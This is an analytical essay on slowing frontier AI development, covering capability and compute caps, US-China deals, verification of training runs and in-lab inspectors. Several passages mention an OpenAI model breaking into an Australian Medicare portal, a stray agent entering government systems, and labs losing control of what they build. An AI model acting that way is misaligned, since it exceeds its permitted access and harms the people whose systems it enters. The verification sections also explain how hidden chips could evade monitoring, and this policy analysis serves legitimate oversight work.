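Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

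They suggest a metric from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If the correct one typically gets a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is four. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one. The natural logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

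OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. If the agreed limits on loss were 0.1 apart, a laboratory would take four and a half years to move from one to the next at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. A compute cap could miss an acceleration like this. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure for that reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

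Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Second, it is easy to game. Third, a laboratory that reached its limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it could go on improving. The third drawback is serious because an agent probably learns much of what it needs for a long break-in during that stage. Competitors would also need a common sample of text that none of them had trained on. Lifland and colleagues would instead use an index that covers the finished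 model, such as Epoch AI's, with some secret tests.

These measures are all proxies for risk, which Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the law might require each company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Even under that limit, one company could run an 11% risk over a year, and three companies could together run a 30% risk. The estimates would also depend on judgement, and Lifland and colleagues admit that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse this.

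Amodei's outline for legislation combines several of these designs. Besides the waiting period, it would let testers block internal training as well as releases, and it would stop companies from passing set capability thresholds without matching progress in safety, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and it is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work.

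### Whether the United States can afford it

In October 2026, Parrack took the safety case for pacing as given and argued that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because its main advantage is in compute, where it is several years ahead, while its research lead is only a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had made a similar argument a year earlier, based on a tenfold compute lead.

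Research speeds up less than in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power a, then

3.5^a = 1.9, so a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

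An exponent of 0.51 is close to a square root. Four times the compute gives about twice the speed.

The estimate can also be used to test the AI Futures Project's caps on research compute. If the Chinese laboratory spends half its compute on research, the American one can match it with 14% of its own. The American laboratory would therefore just keep pace under Larsen and Dean's 15% cap. Under the 5% that Lifland and colleagues would leave for capability research, it would work at 58% of the Chinese laboratory's speed, and an eight-month lead would last about 19 months. Neither result accounts for copying.

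Parrack's calculation for whole countries starts from the nine-to-one ratio in compute, which is uncertain mainly because of smuggled and rented chips. If China has 1 unit of compute and spends half of it on research, it has 0.5 left to deploy. The United States, with 9 units, can spend the same 0.5 on research and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much as China. This assumes only one American research programme. If three competing laboratories each matched China's entire research effort, the United States would have 7.5 left, or 15 times as much as China.

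| American compute advantage | Deployment advantage, one programme | Deployment advantage, three programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 6 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Nothing left |

The conclusion still holds if the ratio is off by a third, but not at the ratio in the last row, which is roughly what the highest estimate of Chinese renting abroad would give. The November 2026 rule on remote access should make that ratio less likely, so whether pacing is possible without losing the lead depends partly on a rule whose effects nobody has seen yet.

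The exponent does not affect this table, because matching China's research compute gives the same speed whatever the exponent is. It does affect how much faster the United States could go if it chose to, and how much a cap would slow it down:

| Exponent | Speed from 3.5 times the compute | Speed left when a cap cuts research from 66% to 15% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 48% |
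| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 35% |

If the exponent is low, extra compute speeds up research only a little, so the American compute advantage helps research less. A cap on compute would also slow research little unless it were very tight. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, because it will run AI researchers as well as experiments. In that case, the same cap would slow research more each year.

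Parrack also treats the deployment advantage as a manpower advantage, with several American AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. This is reasonable while the two sides' models are about equally good, but less so if one side's are clearly better. Kimi K3 never fully exploited any of the browser flaws in the British and American tests, and running nine times as many copies might not have changed that. In a crisis, the government would also have to requisition much of the compute left for deployment, because it would be serving paying customers.

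### How the lead could be lost anyway

China could pool its compute while American companies stayed apart, and CSIS holds that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. If China put half of its national compute into one project, an American laboratory with a fifth of the American total would have to spend 28% of its compute on research to keep up. If a cap limited research to 15% of its compute, it would work at about 73% of the Chinese project's speed. Washington could respond by loosening the cap or letting its laboratories do research jointly. Beijing has not begun such a merger, and Washington would probably have some warning because combining the chips and staff of several large companies is hard to hide. Writing a tight cap into law with no way to adjust it would be a mistake.

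If export controls failed, the cap would have to rise. With twice its counterpart's compute instead of 3.5 times, the American laboratory in the earlier example would need to spend 25% of that compute on research instead of 14%. Amodei therefore wants tight controls together with pacing, and in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, China catches up because Washington left the loopholes open. Chips take time to buy and install, so a government could relax the cap in steps if it noticed the buildup, but its record of detecting smuggled chips promptly is poor.

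The United States could also fall behind without knowing it, because outsiders can't test a model that a Chinese laboratory keeps to itself. Suppose China secretly got two months ahead. If American laboratories then returned to full speed and did research 1.9 times as fast as China, they would gain 0.9 months of progress on it every month and catch up in a little over two months. That is tolerable unless a two-month lead allows China to do something irreversible. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies promising not to advance faster than they safely can should include an escape clause, which would end the promise if it made them fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The clause needs an outside judge, since most companies consider their competitors less cautious.

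The objection about automated research is harder to answer, because such research would make each month of lead matter more. A two-month lead is a 1.6-fold advantage if ability doubles every three months, but a fourfold advantage if it doubles every month. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether better software alone could set off such growth. Many new methods work well only in very large training runs, which slows the process. Davidson guesses that this drag is small, but says companies would have to publish more data to settle the question.

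If he is right, a country that slows down alone at that stage takes a serious risk. But Katzke and Futerman point out that this is also when a laboratory is most likely to lose control of what it builds. The objection is strongest if one believes that China could keep control at a speed at which the United States could not, and there is little evidence for that. A more practical answer is to save the lead for that stage, because a country that has used up an eight-month lead on less dangerous models will have none left when it most needs to slow down.

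### Who would set the pace

Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise see Anthropic's call for a slowdown as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

Whether the charge is fair depends on the design. A cap set at the same percentage for everyone keeps companies in their current order, because the one with the most compute can still do the most research. A waiting period or a limit on how capable models can be holds back whoever is ahead and lets competitors catch up, which would hurt Anthropic more than most. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so start-ups would avoid the costs until they became serious competitors. The objection is still partly right, because mandatory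 tests could discourage a company from getting that far.

Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said when the company raised the idea of a global slowdown in June that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Postponing a model by at least six weeks is some evidence against this. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the law, and Parekh notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

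Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators, outsiders with almost the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company can't force it to do anything. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them the same salaries, they depend on it. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

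The November outline answers part of Karpf's September criticism, because it would legally require evaluators and let testers block a model. It does not solve the problem of pay, but a levy on the companies, collected and spent by a public agency, would help. The companies may not be able to set a common pace by themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

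Leicht expects that support sooner than most people do. He thinks the American lead is large enough, and the speed of AI alarming enough, that Congress or the administration may soon restrict AI progress whatever happens with China. Lifland and colleagues say Washington could order a simple version today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it work better and cost less.

### Countries with no lead to spend

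Britain, France and Japan can't slow the frontier by slowing their own developers, who are already behind it. A country with a tenth of China's compute that spent all of it on research would still move at less than half the speed of a Chinese programme using half of China's compute. If such a country limited its own research, it would hold back its companies and make the world hardly any safer.

Such a country does benefit when the leader slows down. Its hospitals and utilities get more time to fix their software before strong hacking models become widely available, and its developers get a chance to catch up. It may also get better access to AI. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research to about 20% of compute raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Foreign customers would probably get some of that extra compute, although they would depend on American companies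 even more than they do now.

It can also influence the leader's pace, mainly through its market and its data centres. The EU already requires developers to find a model's risks acceptable before they sell it there, and could also ask for audited compute figures. A host country could insist that any American cap also cover research done on its soil. Otherwise a company could move its research abroad to avoid the cap. These countries have more influence together. The Carnegie Endowment thinks no single democracy, including the United States, can supply the world with AI data centres, so Washington needs partners with land, electricity and capital.

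China is behind too, but unlike these countries it has enough compute to overtake the leading American developers if they slowed down too much. It also has little reason to slow down alongside the United States if that would keep it permanently in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would have this effect.

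## Agreements with rivals and common rules among allies

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead over a rival, but it keeps that lead if the rival slows down equally. Even when a deal to slow down would be good for both sides, neither can be sure that the other will keep it, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls the assurance dilemma. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

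### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves.

In their first commitment on AI, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with an official dialogue on military AI.

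After their September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The US announcement was in a White House fact sheet, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese one was in a short Xinhua notice, *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese notice uses the term "AI".

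The November results are less certain. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the two "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives China's account, mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

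| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Covers risks and benefits; Bessent expects it to include testing before release | Covers risks and benefits | What it should produce |
| Incident channel (September) | Direct warnings of serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident, what happens after an alert |
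| Guardrails (November) | "Minimum guardrails" | Xi called for coordination on safety risks | What the guardrails are |
| Military AI (November) | No major military action without human involvement | Xi said AI must stay under human control | What counts as "major" and as involvement |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military commitment would work. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved in the decision. It would be very hard for outsiders to check whether a person made a decision.

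The incident channel needs an alert threshold most urgently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The break-in to the Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI model is a test case. It happened in a third country, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, so a narrow definition of a reportable incident would not have required Washington to tell Beijing. But if a stray American agent had entered a Chinese government system in the same way, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours that nobody had ordered it.

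Experts disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes two positions. Chris McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo expects no arms control but thinks the two governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines. Brookings criticises McGuire's approach for treating a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms negotiation.

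Sharing safety methods would be easier than either. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2026 that both countries would gain from exchanging tests and safeguards, since the next advance could come from China, which also has experience registering and testing models. But some tests are sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighed such risks and found research on verification and shared protocols among the areas more suitable for cooperation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

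### What an agreement would have to verify

A promise to limit AI is worth little if nobody can check it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. For AI, inspectors could use four kinds of check:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Large purchases that don't match the declared sites | Earlier smuggling; secret production | Sales records exist; location checks need new rules and software |
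| Inspecting data centres | Large hidden sites; chips missing from declared ones | Small sites; what the chips are computing | Satellites are available now; visits need consent |
| Monitoring large training runs | Many chips training one model together | Runs below the limit; training split between sites | In development |
| Checking declared workloads | False entries in a company's records | Work on undeclared chips | Ordinary audits could start soon; cheat-resistant tools are not ready |

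AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes counting chips by having manufacturers hand over their production and sales records, which auditors would compare with the compute each country declares. It expresses confidence that the count would be accurate because so few firms make advanced chips.

That is more plausible for future chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggling into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill Huawei's Horinger data centre 16 times. China would also hesitate to declare smuggled chips because American prosecutors could use the list to find the smugglers. A deal might therefore need an amnesty. The uncertainty will matter less as those chips age, if smuggling stops and inspectors can also see Chinese chipmakers' records.

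Satellite images and electricity records reveal large sites better than small ones. With cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 175 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. Running at 40% of full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw only 17.5 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and would need about five months. Cheating at small hidden sites is therefore slow but not harmless, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

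To monitor training, inspectors have to tell it apart from inference, the use of a finished model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification establishes that the chips run only permitted models, which would suit a pause. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. It is probably harder, but pacing requires it because training continues. *AI 2040*, a plan that Lui discusses, would begin with inference-only verification and add training verification later. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

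Reinforcement learning makes both approaches harder. During this training, a model uses much of its compute to produce answers to practice tasks, just as it does when serving customers. A developer could cheat by generating millions of practice answers with a permitted model at a declared site, then training on the best of them at a small hidden site.

Workload checks compare a company's records with what its chips really did. In the system that Larsen and Dean propose, each entry would list the chips and hours a job used, who ran it, and which model and data were involved. An inspector could then rerun a random sample. If a share f of the jobs are false and rerunning a false job always exposes it, a sample of n jobs catches at least one with probability

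1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of a company's reported jobs are false, an inspector who reruns a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the company ran ten thousand jobs or ten million. But rerunning a job requires the model's weights and data, which companies guard most closely. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this problem by showing mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but producing such a proof takes far more computation than the job itself.

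Sampling cannot find a job that ran on a chip outside the records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that developers could use such chips to get around almost any limit on AI research, including limits that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promises to wait 90 days before using a new model for research could break the promise on chips that nobody monitors. The other checks are therefore of little use unless the chip count is reasonably accurate.

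Verification errors also matter more to the weaker side. If the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve for companies applied to whole countries, the United States, with nine times China's compute, could hide an amount equal to 54% of China's total. That is slightly more than China would use if it devoted half its compute to research. China could hide only 6% of its own total. A system accurate enough to reassure the United States might therefore leave China vulnerable.

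*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on, so countries would give up much less by joining.

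### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers argues that an agreement need not wait for these tools, because governments could station inspectors in each other's leading laboratories. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already record much of this information for their own purposes. The inspectors could also question employees, examine hardware and use AI agents to search the files for violations.

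People with that much access could enforce rules too detailed to check by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or a ban on agents starting training runs. They could also measure how much a model improves in the later stages of training and forbid large improvements outside approved fields such as medicine.

One objection is that Chinese inspectors would learn American secrets. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets are easy to steal anyway, and compares its plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But an inspector has to understand an AI experiment to judge whether it breaks the rules, while inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one. The 1991 START treaty even let the host cover the warheads to hide their design.

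China would therefore gain months of research, and the main advantage left to the United States would be compute. That might be acceptable in an emergency, but it is a lot to give up while Washington is trying to stop distillation. China also has reasons to refuse, since inspectors would learn where its most important computers are and which of its chips were smuggled. Inspectors from a third country would reduce both problems if they reported only violations, though both sides would have to trust them not to pass on anything else they saw.

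The nuclear precedent supports a more modest start. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test their verification methods on a few hundred ordinary chips in a neutral country, with no secrets at stake.

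Scholars from the United States, China and elsewhere are already working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), they argue that it could allow more cooperation by giving each side more confidence that the other is keeping its word. Their work doesn't bind either government.

According to AI Frontiers, political will is the only thing missing for a slowdown. American voters might supply some of it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But on the day Trump endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he would not allow strong regulations to "control and suppress" superintelligence.

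### Terms that China could accept

The terms of a deal decide who stays ahead. Suppose the United States leads by 440 points, both countries gain 55 points a month, roughly as in spring 2026, and neither cheats:

| Terms | Gap after one year | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 440 points, or eight months | |
| Both stop now | 440 points for as long as the deal lasts | China |
| Both halve their speed | 440 points, or 16 months at the new pace | China |
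| Neither may pass the present American level | None | United States |

The first two deals would keep China in second place, although they sound even-handed. A common ceiling at the present American level would let China catch up after eight months. A higher ceiling is a possible compromise. If it were set a year's progress above that level, the United States would reach it after 12 months and China after 20. The limits on capability that OpenAI's leaders have proposed could work this way if they applied to both countries.

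The United States would remain stronger even if China caught up in capability, because it could still run about nine times as many copies of its models. Washington would therefore give up less by agreeing to a ceiling on capability, and Beijing would find one less attractive. China might ask for chips in return, and more chips in China would make verification more important.

Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that Washington needs a threat to reach a mutual deal. They propose to "trade throttling for pacing", meaning that the United States should be prepared to throttle China's AI and use that threat to get both countries to slow down. The most obvious way to do the throttling is to restrict China's supply of chips. A deal that lets China catch up would look much better to Beijing if refusing it meant being 16 months behind instead of eight.

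This can work only if Washington is willing to remove the restrictions once China agrees. It did something similar in November 2025, when it suspended its ownership rule and China suspended its controls on rare earths. But the November 2026 rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent presented the chip restrictions as settled policy. A restriction that Washington intends to keep whatever China does gives Beijing no reason to make concessions.

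Amodei's proposal has the same weakness, because he wants both pacing and tight chip controls. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated the essay as American policy, although Trump had rejected its main idea. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. This is a fair description of the plan. Amodei would reply that without a lead, the United States could not safely slow down while it waits for China to agree.

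Xiang's objection leads to the view that controls destroy the trust a deal needs. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further whatever happened at the September summit, and thought more curbs would be counterproductive. If Beijing believes the United States will restrict its access to chips even with an agreement, it has less reason to sign one.

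The events of autumn 2026 support this view only in part. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington announced the new chip rule, so controls do not prevent all cooperation. But China gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an incident channel, while a full list of its chips would show Washington what to restrict next. Controls can give Washington leverage now, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which are harder for outsiders to count than Nvidia's and can make a later agreement harder to verify.

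Goldstein and Salib had earlier proposed in Lawfare that the two countries build advanced AI in a joint laboratory, so that neither would come second. They argued that racing is too risky when the loser could face an opponent with unbeatable military power. With a joint laboratory, the two governments would no longer have to argue over who slows down more, but they would have to agree on who controls the result, and each could use what it learned to continue in secret at home. Countries outside the project would also have good reason to fear it.

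### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and hold back.

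In the series of steps they describe, a rival would begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage such as corrupting a training run, and then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. Physical attack would be the last resort. They suggest building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making the steps clear in advance so that nobody escalates by mistake. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks's centre publishes, also treats sabotage and export controls as a fallback if a country refuses inspectors.

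The proposal requires less trust than a treaty, but it still depends on knowing what the rival is doing. A simple condition shows why. Let q be the chance that the project would bring lasting dominance, D the harm of being dominated, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, w the chance that sabotage starts a war, and W the harm of that war. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

s × q × D > w × W.

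If sabotage works half the time, leads to war a fifth of the time, and war is as bad as being dominated, a state should attack when q is above 40%. If war is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. The leader won't know its rival's threshold, and the rival can't measure q. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related criticism that watching data centres can miss a breakthrough in algorithms, and that states that spy harder to make up for this may provoke the conflict they fear.

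The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, and even partial retaliation would be terrible. A state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and the strike has to work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that this rewards striking early and makes crises less stable. They also doubted that a state could reliably destroy a capability spread across many computers. A developer that keeps copies of its model weights at several sites could start again, perhaps with more secrecy and military protection.

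Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, have a point that states are likely to consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But frontier training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a software fault. A working channel for communicating about incidents would be useful in that case, even between countries that agree on nothing else.

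### Common rules among allies

Allies have an easier problem, since they don't suspect each other of seeking military dominance, but they still compete for companies and investment. Suppose two neighbouring countries have one developer each, and a testing rule for domestic companies delays every release by four weeks. If only one country adopts the rule, its developer loses four weeks to the other on each release, so each government is tempted to wait. If they adopt the rule together, neither developer falls behind the other, so neither government gains by waiting.

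The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. Rules like this become harder to avoid as more countries share them, because a company would have to give up more customers to escape them. A shared rule also delays companies less. If five countries each required their own four-week test, one after another, testing would take 20 weeks, compared with four if they all accepted the same test.

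To apply common rules, allies have to trust each other's test results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024, works on common testing methods. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on a Meta model and found that small differences in method changed the results. In December 2025 the members renamed the network, dropping "safety" and adding "measurement, evaluation and science".

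The network cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but its members can learn a lot about foreign models without anyone's permission if the weights are public or the developer sells access. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gave both governments the same evidence about its hacking ability, and other members could use that evidence to warn their own hospitals and banks.

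Common rules do not bind outsiders who do not need access to the market. A Chinese company can ignore European testing requirements if it sells only at home, and people in Europe can still download its model if the weights are public. Market rules also have little effect on a model that its developer uses only for its own research, or on a foreign army. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses even within the EU. Common rules reduce careless competition among the countries that adopt them, but they cannot stop a rival state from overtaking those countries.

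For most middle powers that adopt common rules, the United States is the most important country outside the agreement. In August 2025, Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, so a country that makes market access conditional on following its rules risks tariffs. A group of countries is harder to punish than one, though each member would still be tempted to make a separate deal with Trump.

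China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* predicts that China will gain influence in international organisations because the Trump administration rejects global AI governance, but adds that those organisations may lose influence. China's partners and America's allies could end up with different sets of tests. A developer could then pick the easier set, unless the two groups at least agree on how to measure the worst risks.

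Some middle powers would rather build a frontier model together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Pooling resources would stop members from competing with one another and let them agree on safety rules before they start. But it would not put them at the frontier soon. The EU's five planned gigafactories, if built at their minimum size and all used for one training run, would have a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI expects the largest run to need in late 2027.

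Joint projects are also slow. The EU and the European Space Agency set up the Galileo satellite navigation programme in 2003 to reduce dependence on American GPS, but its first services didn't begin until December 2016. That delay was tolerable because a navigation system stays useful for decades. An AI model is out of date within a year or two, so a joint project would do better to start from the best open-weight models and concentrate on security, testing and public services.

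Middle powers may have more influence over an agreement between the United States and China, because inspectors would need their companies' records. TSMC has records of how many processors it has made, and SK Hynix and Samsung have records of how much memory they have shipped. An Nvidia H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 600,000 unaccounted-for stacks could mean 100,000 undeclared chips. South Korea could offer such records to both sides. Taiwan's would be just as useful, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not let the Taiwanese government sign the agreement as a state.
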